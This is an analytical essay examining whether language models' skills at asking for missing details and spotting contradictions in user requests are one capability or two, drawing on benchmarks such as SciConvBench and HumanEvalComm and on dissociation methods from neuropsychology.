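# Asking for missing information and detecting contradictions in user requests: one capability of language models or two?

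## Missing details, contradictions and what would make them separate capabilities

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes receive faulty requests. Some requests are missing information that the task needs, so several results would fit them. Researchers call these requests incomplete or underspecified. A request is inconsistent if it contains a contradiction, meaning statements that cannot all hold, so that no result fits all of them. A good assistant asks about the missing detail and points out the contradiction before it answers or acts.

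Asking for missing information and detecting contradictions may be one capability, roughly the ability to recognize when a request isn't ready to work on. If so, a developer can test a model on either fault to learn how well it handles both, and training on either should help with both. If they are separate, a model can ask excellent questions about missing details and still start work on a specification that contradicts itself.

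### One garden, two faults

A user asks how much it would cost to fence a rectangular garden, 4 m by 5 m, at £10 a metre. The perimeter is 18 m, so the answer is £180. This request is clean, meaning complete and consistent, so a model has no reason to ask anything.

If we delete the price, the perimeter is still 18 m, but the cost is 18 times an unknown number. The model can ask for the price, give the cost as a formula, or guess a typical price.

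Restoring the price and adding the sentence "its area is 24 square metres" makes the problem contradictory, because a 4 m by 5 m rectangle has an area of 20 square metres. A model can still multiply the perimeter by the price and get £180 without using the area. The missing price prevents the calculation, but a model can detect the impossible area only by checking a number it doesn't need for the answer.

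Some missing details are just as easy to overlook. If the user had forgotten to mention a 1 m opening for a gate, the calculation would still give £180, which would be wrong. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps), the completion rate fell 57 percentage points below its level with full instructions when the goal of the task was missing or vague, in part because agents paused to ask. When a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but every finished run failed the check for that constraint. So whether a fault hinders a model depends on which part of the task it affects as well as on its type, and a fair comparison of missing details and contradictions has to account for that.

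### The formal version

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained coding models to ask questions, describes the distinction using sets. *R* is the set of requirements that a request states, *H* is the set of all programs that meet them, and *W* is the set of programs the user would accept.

- A request is ambiguous if *W* is only a part of *H*: some program meets every stated requirement and is still not what the user wanted.
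- A request is incomplete if there is an unstated requirement that, once added to *R*, shrinks *H* to exactly *W*.
- A request is inconsistent if *H* is empty.

The running example is a function that should return a list "with elements incremented by a number". The number is missing, so *H* contains a program that adds 1, another that adds 2, and so on. In the inconsistent version, the description specifies an increment of 1, but the sample output for [1, 2, 3] is [3, 4, 5].

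Every incomplete request is therefore also ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues note. The reverse nearly follows too, because the definition doesn't limit what may count as an unstated requirement. When a request is contradictory, *H* is empty and can't contain the program the user wants, so at least one stated requirement must be wrong. More detail can fill a gap, but further requirements can only shrink *H*, so the user has to withdraw something to repair a contradiction.

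Wu and colleagues also define inconsistency as two requirements that no program can meet together. This pairwise wording leaves out the garden example, where the width, length and area conflict only when all three are combined, since any two of them fit some garden. The empty-set definition does cover this case. A model that compared statements two at a time would miss the contradiction.

*Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) defines the same pair of faults for problem solving in general, but adds that the competing solutions must differ in a way that matters to the task. The request also leaves out the colour of the fence, but there is no reason to ask about it if it does not affect the price. It can be hard to tell in advance which missing details matter. *LHAW* (2026) tests this by removing details from long tasks, running agents on the altered tasks and sorting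 the missing details by whether the outcomes fail, diverge or stay the same.

The neat contrast between "many results" and "no result" has a serious challenger. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWEDIT*, argue that a problem with conflicting conditions is "typically not unsolvable but multiply solvable". Their method takes each largest possible group of statements that agree with one another and solves the problem for that group. The garden then has three answers:

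| Statement dropped | Garden that remains | Perimeter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of 24 m² | 4 m by 5 m | 18 m | £180 |
| Length of 5 m | 4 m by 6 m | 20 m | £200 |
| Width of 4 m | 4.8 m by 5 m | 19.6 m | £196 |

The two views give different advice about a user who only wants to know whether £250 will cover the job. By the empty-set definition the question has no answer, because there is no such garden. By Tang and colleagues' account the answer is yes, whichever statement is wrong. (Assuming only one is. The user may have mistyped two.)

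Seen this way, a contradictory request also lacks a detail, because the user hasn't said which statement to give up. That is probably the best argument from definitions for a single capability, since in both cases the model has to see that several answers are possible and let the user choose. But the argument applies only after the model has noticed the conflict. Tang and colleagues found that models often pick one answer without saying that others are possible. Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest of the three commercial models they tried, gave exactly the right set of answers on 28% of problems even when told to list them all. Their training objective doesn't specify how a model decides that a problem needs more than one answer.

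### Ambiguity and false premises

Ambiguity, in the narrow sense, comes from wording that can be read in more than one way. "Fence the garden behind the shed, which is 4 m by 5 m" leaves it unclear whether the garden or the shed has those dimensions. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates ambiguity from missing information by splitting the work into two stages. A model first turns the text into variables and constraints, then solves for the variable the user asked about. A request is ambiguous if the first stage can produce more than one problem from the same text. Information is missing if the problem is clear but the known values do not determine that variable.

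The difference affects how a model could notice the fault. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in the text, while a missing detail is not. The statements that make up a contradiction are also in the text, so a model can find the contradiction by checking them against one another. To find a missing detail, it needs an idea of what the task requires and has to notice what is absent. On this point, the definitions favour two capabilities.

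Papers label these faults inconsistently. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" as an example of ambiguity, though the question lacks a detail (which film). A taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead classes ambiguous words as underspecification. *CoDiQ* (2026) uses a checking prompt that labels problems with missing information, contradictions or ambiguity all as "unsolvable". A good score on a test of "ambiguity" may therefore be strong or weak evidence of how well a model handles missing information, and a score for spotting "unsolvable" problems can hide a large difference in how well it detects each fault.

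False premises also differ from contradictions. Suppose the user describes the 4 m by 5 m garden as "the size of a tennis court". The request still has one answer, £180, and the model needs to know about tennis courts to object. Every contradiction involves at least one false statement, but a false premise can occur without a contradiction. The distinction is not completely clear-cut, because recognising the garden contradiction also depends on knowing how area relates to length and width. Still, a model could be good at checking a request against itself and poor at correcting false claims about the world.

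### From noticing to asking

To get from a faulty request to a good result, a model has to notice the fault, decide to raise it, word the question or objection, and use the reply. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) lists three steps: when to ask, what to ask and how to respond to the answer. The first combines noticing and deciding, which we need to separate to judge whether asking for missing information and detecting contradictions are one capability or two.

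There is good reason to think that models can notice missing information without asking about it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) found in *CLAM* that the models of the time could identify ambiguous questions when prompted to check, but normally answered them without asking the user anything. They guessed that the training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted the behaviour of deep research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer, into three groups: unaware of the gap, aware but proceeding on a stated assumption, and asking. "Unaware" was the most common for every agent. When agents did acknowledge a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. An agent that noticed the gap but didn't mention it would also be counted as "unaware", so these counts give only a lower bound on how often agents noticed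 gaps.

Asking the right question is a separate skill. Li and colleagues gave models problems with exactly one missing value and asked them to pick, from a list, the question that would make each problem solvable. Leading models of early 2025 scored over 80% on school mathematics but only 40–50% on logic and planning, and they often failed on problems whose complete versions they could solve. When the details contradict each other, the question also shouldn't presume which one is wrong. If a user describes a rectangle as 4 m by 5 m with an area of 24 square metres, "Is the length really 5 m?" presumes that the length is the mistake. A model can avoid this by asking, "4 m by 5 m gives 20 square metres, not 24; which figure is wrong?"

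The model must also handle the user's reply differently in each case. If the user supplies a missing price, the model adds it to what it already has. If the user says that the garden is 6 m long, the model must discard the 5 m figure and use 6 m from then on.

A model that fails at only one of these steps can score zero on a test, just like a model that fails at all of them. A model can also reach the correct result without raising the problem with the user, through a lucky guess or a sensible repair that it never mentions. This is silent resolution, and a test that grades only the final result counts it as a success.

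### Three hypotheses

Asking for missing information and detecting contradictions may be one skill. A model may track whether exactly one result fits the user's statements, and use the same internal signal when no result fits (a contradiction) and when several do (missing information).

Asking for missing information and detecting contradictions may instead be two capabilities. Spotting a gap requires knowing what tasks of that kind need, while spotting a contradiction requires checking statements against each other. If so, a model can be good at one without being good at the other.

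A middle position is that models notice both faults about equally well but differ in how readily they mention each. Asking for a missing price is ordinary courtesy, but telling users that their figures are impossible means correcting them, which one company's training may have encouraged and another's discouraged. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), on which a different model led for each fault, leans towards this view in one respect, calling silent resolution "a confrontation failure, not a knowledge failure".

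| Hypothesis | Rankings of models | Training on one fault | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | The same order for both faults, apart from noise | Improves both | Whatever helps with one fault helps with the other |
| Two skills | The order can differ, even on tests of noticing alone | Improves that fault and leaves the other much as it was | A reminder to look for gaps does little for contradictions |
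| Shared skill, different tendencies to speak up | The order differs in what models tell the user, not in what they notice | Changes how often a model speaks up, more than what it notices | An instruction to report any problem removes much of the difference |

None of these predictions is conclusive. Matching rankings are weak evidence for one skill, because larger models tend to do better at most things. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) raises the general question of whether one broad ability or several distinct ones explain models' scores, and how each relates to model size. Transfer in training can also mislead, because a model that has learned to query everything will catch more gaps and contradictions without getting better at telling faulty requests from sound ones.

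### What a dissociation would show

The usual method for testing whether two abilities are separate comes from the study of brain injury. In a single dissociation, one ability changes or differs while the other does not. For example, a model might match other models at asking for missing prices but overlook far more contradictions. But the difference may arise only because contradictions are harder to detect. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces this objection to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who warned in 1955 that damage might impair vision and spare touch only because vision was more vulnerable.

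Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. For language models, that means finding one model that scores higher on missing information and another that scores higher on contradictions. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives a short proof of why such a double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose that both scores depend on a single ability and that more of it never lowers either score. If model P beats model Q on missing information, P must have more of the ability, but if Q also beats P on contradictions, Q must have more. This is impossible, so a single ability of that kind cannot explain the scores.

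If the differences are real, that result rules out one skill as the whole explanation. It does not establish two skills, because the middle hypothesis could produce the same result. Suppose each model has an internal signal of trouble that averages 0 for clean requests and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model speaks up when the signal passes a threshold. With the threshold at 1, it catches 84% of faulty requests and objects needlessly to 16% of clean ones. With the threshold at 2, it catches 50% and objects needlessly to about 2%. Now suppose model P uses the low threshold for gaps and the high one for contradictions, and model Q does the reverse. P catches 84% of gaps and 50% of contradictions, while Q catches 50% and 84%, even though they are equally good at noticing both kinds of fault. Only their rates of needless objection to clean requests would show that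 the models differ in threshold rather than skill.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) built a neural network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations in it, which they attributed to the expected tails of a bell curve. Anyone who compares several models across several subjects will find some reversals by chance.

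Even a real double dissociation does not always mean that a system has separate parts. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, describe a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to another set hurt concrete words more. The network had no separate module for either kind of word, but concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on one set of connections. Asking for missing information and detecting contradictions could likewise rely on the same mechanisms in different proportions, which would make "one or two?" partly a question of degree.

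*Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* reports the view that dissociations are neither necessary nor sufficient for separate processes, and recommends a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. This pattern also rules out a possibility that Schmidt and Biafora's proof leaves open, a single trait that helps with one fault and hurts with the other.

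Davies concludes that a double dissociation is evidence for the best available explanation and never a proof, which seems right. Davies also notes that researchers who compare patients assume all healthy minds share the same basic layout, so that differences between patients come from the injuries. This assumption carries over badly to language models, because two models from different companies share no such starting point. A closer parallel is to train one model on one fault and test it on both faults before and after. Language models also allow a more direct approach than patients do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for the mechanisms inside a model that carry out each kind of task, and tests by intervention whether it has found the right ones.

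## How far SciConvBench supports separate capabilities

SciConvBench tests whether a model can turn a faulty scientific request into a usable one. Its 1,142 cases come from fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. Somasekharan and colleagues began with complete problems, then made 570 cases by deleting details and 572 by inserting conflicting statements. The tested model can ask a simulated user one question per turn, for up to 11 turns, and then writes a final specification of the task. It is instructed to look for gaps and contradictions.

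A case counts as a grounded resolution only if the model raised every planted fault with the user and the specification repairs them all while keeping the user's intended task intact. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 did best on missing information, with 52.7% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41.7%, but on contradictions it scored 56.0% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.7%. The paper concludes that the two are "separable scientific dialogue skills".

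If the scores measure what they are meant to, this double dissociation would rule out a single ability as the whole explanation. The paper's appendix has enough detail to check much of that assumption.

### The two kinds of case hold different numbers of faults

One appendix table lists 10,595 missing details and 3,380 contradictions, sorted by the part of the task they affect. These totals must count each fault five times, once per model, because otherwise the average missing-information case would have more than 18 missing details, above the stated maximum of ten. Dividing by five leaves 2,119 missing details, or about 3.7 per missing-information case, and 676 contradictions, or about 1.2 per contradiction case.

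The difference matters because a model gets no credit for a case unless it resolves every fault. Suppose a model resolves each fault, of either kind, 70% of the time. If faults are independent, it resolves 3.7 faults with probability 0.7^3.7, about 27%, and 1.2 faults with probability 0.7^1.2, about 65%. It would score more than twice as high on contradictions despite handling both kinds equally well. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 41.7% and 82.7% are not comparable. Comparing two models on the same kind of case is still fair, since both face the same faults.

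Real faults are far from independent. GPT-5.2 resolved 45.1% of individual missing details and 45.6% of whole missing-information cases. If the faults were independent, it would have resolved only about 5% of the cases. Some cases probably contain only one or two gaps, and a model that loses track of the user's intent fails to resolve any of the faults in a case. Extra faults therefore reduce a model's chance of resolving a case by less than the 70% example suggests, but the case rates don't show how much less.

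Scoring each fault separately avoids the problem. The paper gives grounded resolution rates for seven categories of fault (boundary conditions, geometry, numerical settings and so on). Weighting these by the number of faults in each category gives totals that the paper doesn't report:

| Model | Missing details resolved | Contradictions resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 58% |
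| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 67% |

The leader still changes between the columns. Every model also still scores higher on contradictions, though GPT-OSS-120B only slightly.

The higher scores on contradictions deserve less weight because they depend on the field. Averaged over the five models, the rate of grounded resolution of whole cases in fluid mechanics was 20% for missing information and 45% for contradictions. In solid mechanics, the rates were 31% and 65%. In differential equations, both rates were 53%, and in materials science the rate was lower for contradictions (47%) than for missing information (52%). The two fields with higher scores on contradictions are the two that Somasekharan and colleagues describe as having many faults per case.

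Models also raised nearly equal shares of missing details (53%) and contradictions (55%), averaged over fields and models, whether or not they then resolved them. This measure gives a case with one gap as much weight as a case with ten. Models seem to struggle mainly with long lists of gaps, and the one-question rule makes those lists harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 2.5 turns on missing-information cases, too few to ask about the average of 3.7 gaps one at a time.

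### The change of leader is not a fluke of the cases

GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on missing information in all four fields, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on contradictions in all four. Converting the field percentages back into cases gives GPT-5.2 260 of the 570 missing-information cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro 191. For the 572 contradiction cases, the totals are 315 for GPT-5.2 and 427 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Juola and Plunkett's warning about chance reversals is a good reason to check whether these gaps could be due to luck in the choice of cases. Luck is a poor explanation here, because each gap is more than four times its standard error.

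The results by category of fault show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on missing details in all seven categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on contradictions in five, tied on units, and trailed only on miscellaneous faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on missing details and lost to it on contradictions, so the pattern does not depend on GPT-5.2 alone.

GPT-5.2's results for individual contradictions are inconsistent with its results for whole cases. It failed 257 contradiction cases, each with at least one contradiction it didn't resolve, so it can have resolved at most 419 of the 676 contradictions, or 62%. The category rates, however, add up to 69%. Something differs between the two sets of results, perhaps the scoring rule or the set of cases. The ranking doesn't depend on which is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro completely resolved 427 cases, each with at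 least one contradiction, so it resolved at least 63% of the contradictions.

Other numbers disagree too:

- The abstract gives 52.7% as the best model's resolution rate on missing information in fluid mechanics, while the discussion gives the same figure as GPT-5.2's overall rate. In the detailed results, no model reaches 52.7% in fluid mechanics by either measure of resolution. The best grounded rate there is 28.5%, which the discussion reports as 29.8%.
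- Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.7% on contradictions doesn't follow from its four field results. They give 74.7% if every case counts equally and 76.2% if every field does.
- By definition, the final resolution rate is the sum of grounded and silent resolutions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on fluid contradictions the sum is 67.8%, but the listed final rate is 84.5%. That column apparently leaves out the check on the user's intent.
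- Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a grounded rate of 48.5% on missing information in materials science, yet it raised only 35.0% of the missing details on average. A grounded case is one where the model raised all of them, so the second figure can't be lower than the first.

None of this reverses the order of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it means differences of a few points between models are not worth interpreting.

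### Five models say little about how related the skills are

When a different model leads on each test, the two scores don't rank models in exactly the same order. This doesn't show how closely the scores are related across models in general, which a developer would want to know before using one test to stand in for both.

If we average each model's four field rates, the correlation between the two tasks is 0.19, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. With only five models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.92, which is consistent with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a strong trade-off. Using the rates for single faults instead gives a correlation of about 0.01, and the interval is still too wide to tell us much. Even these wide intervals overstate the information available, because the calculation treats the models as independent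 when two come from Google and two from OpenAI.

The paper's results section calls the two "related but not identical capabilities". The evidence that they are not identical is reasonable, at least as a description of performance on this test, but there is almost no evidence that they are related.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own dialogues

The main scores come from a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also scored highest on contradictions. Somasekharan and colleagues compared three model judges with a human expert on 80 dialogues. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

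| What the judge decided | Kappa with the human expert |
|---|---|
| Did the final specification resolve the faults? | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Did the model resolve them through conversation? | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Did the model explicitly flag the contradiction? | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Did the specification keep the user's intent? | 0.05 to 0.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a moderate 0.47 on the second question. The judges agreed with the expert on explicit flagging only about half the time.

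The paper treats the last two measures as secondary diagnostics. That is fair for flagging, which isn't part of the headline score. But intent affects that score, because a case must pass the intent check to count as a grounded resolution. The judges agreed with the expert on that check barely more than chance would predict.

In one of the dialogues, GPT-5.2, acting as judge, wrongly gave the assistant no credit for raising a conflict. The user asked for the depth of water after a hydraulic jump, calculated with Bernoulli's equation. The equation assumes that no energy is lost, but a hydraulic jump loses a lot. The assistant pointed this out, and the user agreed to use the momentum equation instead. The human expert counted the conflict as raised and resolved. GPT-5.2 did not, apparently because the assistant's next question was about something else.

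Self-preference is a separate worry. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges favour their own outputs even when the criteria are entirely objective. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was its own. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges favour other models from their own family about as much as they favour themselves, so the problem would extend to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

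Self-preference probably didn't produce the change of leader, though it may well have inflated Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on contradictions. A judge equally generous to Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tasks would also have helped it on missing information, where GPT-5.2 still won. To change the leader, the bias would have to be much stronger for contradictions. It would also have to be large, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on contradictions is about 20 points in the detailed results, twice the largest shift Pombal and colleagues saw on the medical benchmark.

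The share of planted faults that each model raised provides a check on the ranking without the unreliable intent scores. On this measure, the judges' scores correlated with the expert's at 0.90 or higher. Averaged over fields, GPT-5.2 raised more of the missing details than Gemini 2.5 Pro (71% against 51%) but fewer of the contradictions (52% against 82%). The reversal is, if anything, clearer than in the headline scores, although the same judge produced these numbers and the expert checked only Gemini 2.5 Pro's dialogues.

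### The robustness checks leave out the comparison between models

Somasekharan and colleagues respond to such worries with three checks on the same 80 cases, and report stable conclusions across judges, prompts and simulated users. With three models playing the user and three wordings of the instructions, the grounded rate stayed between 37.5% and 42.5% for missing information and between 47.5% and 52.5% for contradictions. In every condition, final specifications were correct more often than the conversation justified. This is decent support for the paper's other main finding, that models often resolve faults silently.

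But all three checks used only Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, so they can't show whether the ranking of models is stable. GPT-5.2 might not still lead on missing information with a different judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might not still lead on contradictions with a different simulated user. The expert annotation has the same limit. One person rated one model's dialogues, so the ratings can't show whether the judge treats other models more harshly. The original judging cost about $151, so having a second judge score all five models would have been affordable.

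The subset's rates are also unrepresentative, because its cases were selected to give a set mix of outcomes, including grounded, silent and failed resolutions. That selection is sensible for testing a judge. The prompt check may not have held everything else fixed. According to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user throughout, but the results for the original prompt are identical on every measure to those from the other check in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user.

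### What the test cases can and cannot separate

The most striking result is Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% grounded resolution on contradictions in differential equations. Somasekharan and colleagues present it as an extreme example of silent repair, since the model's final specifications were right in 31.5% of these cases. A fault in the test set-up seems at least as likely. The model apparently asked no questions in any of the 73 cases, although it raised between 50% and 60% of contradictions in each of the other three fields. It also scored 0% for staying consistent with the conversation, which is odd because, without any questions, there would have been no conversation to contradict. The zero therefore shouldn't count as evidence about Claude's abilities. Leaving this field out doesn't affect the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

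Some of the contradiction cases also aren't contradictions in the strict sense. In one case that is, the user specifies one type of element for a simulation but attaches an input file that uses another, and a model can catch this by comparing the two. In the hydraulic jump request, a reader needs to know some physics to see any conflict, so it is closer to a false premise. A model could therefore outscore others on this half of the benchmark partly because it knows more about fluids.

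Many contradiction cases may also be missing information. In one, the user asks for steady heat flow through a slab "with no time dependence" but supplies an equation in which temperature changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end, none of which the user had given, and then switched to the steady equation without saying so. Its questions were reasonable but earned no credit, because the contradiction was the only flaw deliberately added to the request.

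This makes GPT-5.2's weak result harder to interpret. It asked plenty of questions, averaging 4.3 turns on cases with an average of 1.2 planted contradictions, and it used all its turns in 19% of cases. But in three of the four fields, fewer than 40% of its questions were about a planted contradiction. It may have missed the contradictions, or it may have detected them but given priority to missing information, in which case its strength on one task interfered with the other. The paper notes, however, that running out of turns doesn't by itself predict whether a model recovers the planted fault.

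Filtering may have exaggerated the differences between models. The benchmark excludes cases that all the tested models solved well in a pilot run. Removing them can't reverse a ranking, but it widens the gaps in percentage terms. The appendix also mentions a filter for "shallow" inconsistencies but no equivalent for missing information, so the two sets of cases may have been selected differently.

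The missing-information half of SciConvBench looks easier for newer models. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations, most of them more recent, on 40 SciConvBench cases. When information was missing, the models recovered between 63% and 99% of the withheld facts, and Claude Opus 5.5 recovered the most. Each model also played the user it was questioning, so these rates depend on how it performed in both roles. The paper gives no matching rate for contradictions, so it can't show whether different models still lead on the two tasks.

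SciConvBench's most important limitation for the three hypotheses is that every request it contains is flawed. Without clean requests for comparison, the scores can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is better than GPT-5.2 at spotting contradictions or just more likely to mention them. They also can't show whether GPT-5.2 is better at spotting missing details or just more likely to ask about them. The reversal in the models' ranking is evidence against a single skill fully explaining the scores, but it could reflect either two separate skills or one shared skill and different tendencies to mention each kind of problem.

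## Experiments that damage the same problem in different ways

The missing-information cases in SciConvBench contain about three times as many faults as its contradiction cases, so we can't tell from its scores which kind of fault is harder for models. A fairer comparison makes two damaged versions of the same clean problem, one with something removed and one with a conflict added. Researchers have done this with coding problems, school arithmetic and questions about supplied texts, but they disagree about which kind of damage is worse. Two of the studies got opposite results even though they used the same 164 coding problems and had one model in common.

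Teuber's warning about single dissociations applies here. If models handle contradictions worse than missing information, the contradictions may simply have been harder. If the order reverses when researchers insert the faults differently, the result reflects the method of insertion more than the models' abilities.

### Early coding models asked more often about gaps

Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, rewrote the 164 Python problems of HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, a short description of what it should do and, in most cases, some examples of correct output. Hidden tests, about eight per problem, then check the code. A software engineer damaged every problem by hand in three ways, and a second engineer reviewed the results:

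- For the incomplete version, the engineer deleted part of the description, so that nobody could write the right code without asking.
- For the inconsistent version, the engineer mainly changed the outputs in the examples, so that they no longer matched the description.
- For the ambiguous version, the engineer made the wording unclear. Vague wording alone rarely forced a question, because the examples gave away the meaning, so this version usually contains some wrong information too.

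The function used earlier to illustrate the formal definitions, which should add 1 to each element of a list, comes from this set. In its incomplete version, the sentence breaks off after "incremented" and the examples are missing.

Wu and Fard told five models from 2023 and early 2024 to reply with either code or clarifying questions. They counted a reply without code as a question. Another language model answered the questions, and the tested model then wrote its final code.

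| Model | Asked about gap | Asked about contradiction | Passed, clean | Passed, gap | Passed, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 31.7% | 5.8% | 65.6% | 28.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 48.7% | 15.0% | 71.8% | 45.1% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat 7B | 37.7% | 28.1% | 12.8% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 7.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% | 15.2% | 32.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.8% | 76.8% | 47.0% | 67.7% |

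ChatGPT asked about gaps five times as often as about contradictions, and DeepSeek Coder three times as often. Wu and Fard suggest that detecting contradictions takes stronger reasoning. In a side experiment with the undamaged descriptions, ChatGPT replied without code 3.3% of the time. So it questioned contradictory problems only about 2.5 percentage points more often than undamaged ones, and seems to have missed nearly all the contradictions or noticed them without asking.

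CodeQwen reversed the pattern, but its percentages correspond to only 2 and 12 replies out of 154. That difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small enough for scoring errors to matter. In one contradictory problem, the example gives the area of a triangle with a side of 5 and a height of 3 as 15, when it should be 7.5. CodeLlama wrote the correct function but then repeated 15 as its output, without pointing out that the function returns 7.5. The scoring counted this reply as a question because it mixed explanation with code, although CodeLlama had asked nothing. When students checked a sample of replies by hand, the percentage they counted as questions for CodeQwen was within 3 points of the automatic result. That is accurate enough for differences as large as ChatGPT's, but it leaves some doubt about CodeQwen's difference of 6.5 points.

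ChatGPT and CodeQwen don't form a convincing double dissociation either. ChatGPT was far ahead on gaps, but CodeQwen led on contradictions by only three replies. The two DeepSeek models come closer to one. DeepSeek Coder asked about more of the gaps (75 against 58), and DeepSeek Chat asked about more of the contradictions (43 against 23). But DeepSeek Chat often left out the formatting that marks code as code, which is why it passed so few of the clean problems. The missing formatting may also have made some of its answers look like questions.

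Wu and Fard also built an agent, Okanagan, that has ChatGPT write code, look for questions to ask about it, and then rewrite the code using the answers. It asked about 93% of the incomplete problems and 55% of the contradictory ones, both large increases. But it also often asked about clean problems, and because the scoring treated a question there as a failure, it passed only 27.5% of them. If its code was otherwise as good as ChatGPT's, and it asked regardless of whether the code was right, it questioned about 58% of the clean problems. By that rough estimate, Okanagan was no more likely to question a contradictory problem than a clean one, though it was still more likely to question an incomplete one.

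### Why the contradictory versions passed more tests

Every model in the table passed more of the contradictory problems than the incomplete ones, mostly because of how the engineers planted the contradictions. They falsified the examples but left the description unchanged, and the hidden tests still checked for the described behavior. A model could therefore pass by following the description and ignoring the examples. On an incomplete problem, a model could pass only by guessing correctly or having memorized the original benchmark.

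ChatGPT passed 53.3% of the contradictory problems and asked about only 5.8%, so it must have resolved at least 47% of them without asking. The pass rates don't show whether it noticed the bad examples and ignored them or never compared them with the description.

The model that answered the tested models' questions also inflated some scores. It was supposed to reveal nothing when a tested model had asked nothing, but in the hand-checked sample it gave away the answer in 33–41% of such cases for the four models other than ChatGPT. This may partly explain how CodeQwen passed 47% of the incomplete problems after asking about almost none of them. The leaks don't explain why contradictions did less harm than missing information, because ChatGPT was given the answer in under 1% of such cases and its pass rate was still 25 points higher on the contradictory problems than on the incomplete ones.

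*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) damaged the same 164 problems and got the opposite result. It also used 974 simpler problems from another benchmark, MBPP. GPT-4 wrote the incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions, and five researchers checked every one. They found the intended fault in 93% of the first drafts, and the team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then had to write code without being able to ask questions.

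On HumanEval, GPT-4 passed 73.8% of the clean problems, 45.1% of the incomplete ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. No model passed more than 9.1% of the contradictory problems. On MBPP, contradictions also lowered pass rates more than any other fault for all seven models, but sometimes only slightly more. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, for example, passed 27.8% of the incomplete problems and 26.7% of the contradictory ones.

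DeepSeek Coder was tested in both studies, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On clean HumanEval problems, it passed 71.8% in Wu and Fard's study and 75.6% in that of Larbi and colleagues. On contradictory ones, it passed 61.6% and 8.5%. The model's age, its size and the subject matter can't explain the 53-point difference on contradictory problems. The chance to ask questions in Wu and Fard's study explains at most part of it. There, the model asked questions on about 15% of the contradictory problems and received leaked answers on perhaps another 32%. Even if every one of those answers had turned a failing program into a passing one, they would account for only 47 points.

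The contradictions must therefore differ. Larbi and colleagues put the conflict in the requirements. One MBPP problem asks for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism, and its contradictory version demands both code output and a textual formula. The model returned both and failed because the tests expected a single number. The two demands are incompatible, and the model has no obvious correct version to fall back on. Wu and Fard instead give correct requirements and attach a wrong worked example.

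It's debatable whether such a failure should count as one. If no program fits a contradictory request, any code the model writes must violate one of the conflicting statements. Tests that accept only the original program require it to violate a particular one, and the model can't know which. GPT-4's code for the contradictory HumanEval problems ran without errors 95% of the time, and some of it may have been a reasonable attempt at an impossible request.

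### Problems with both faults

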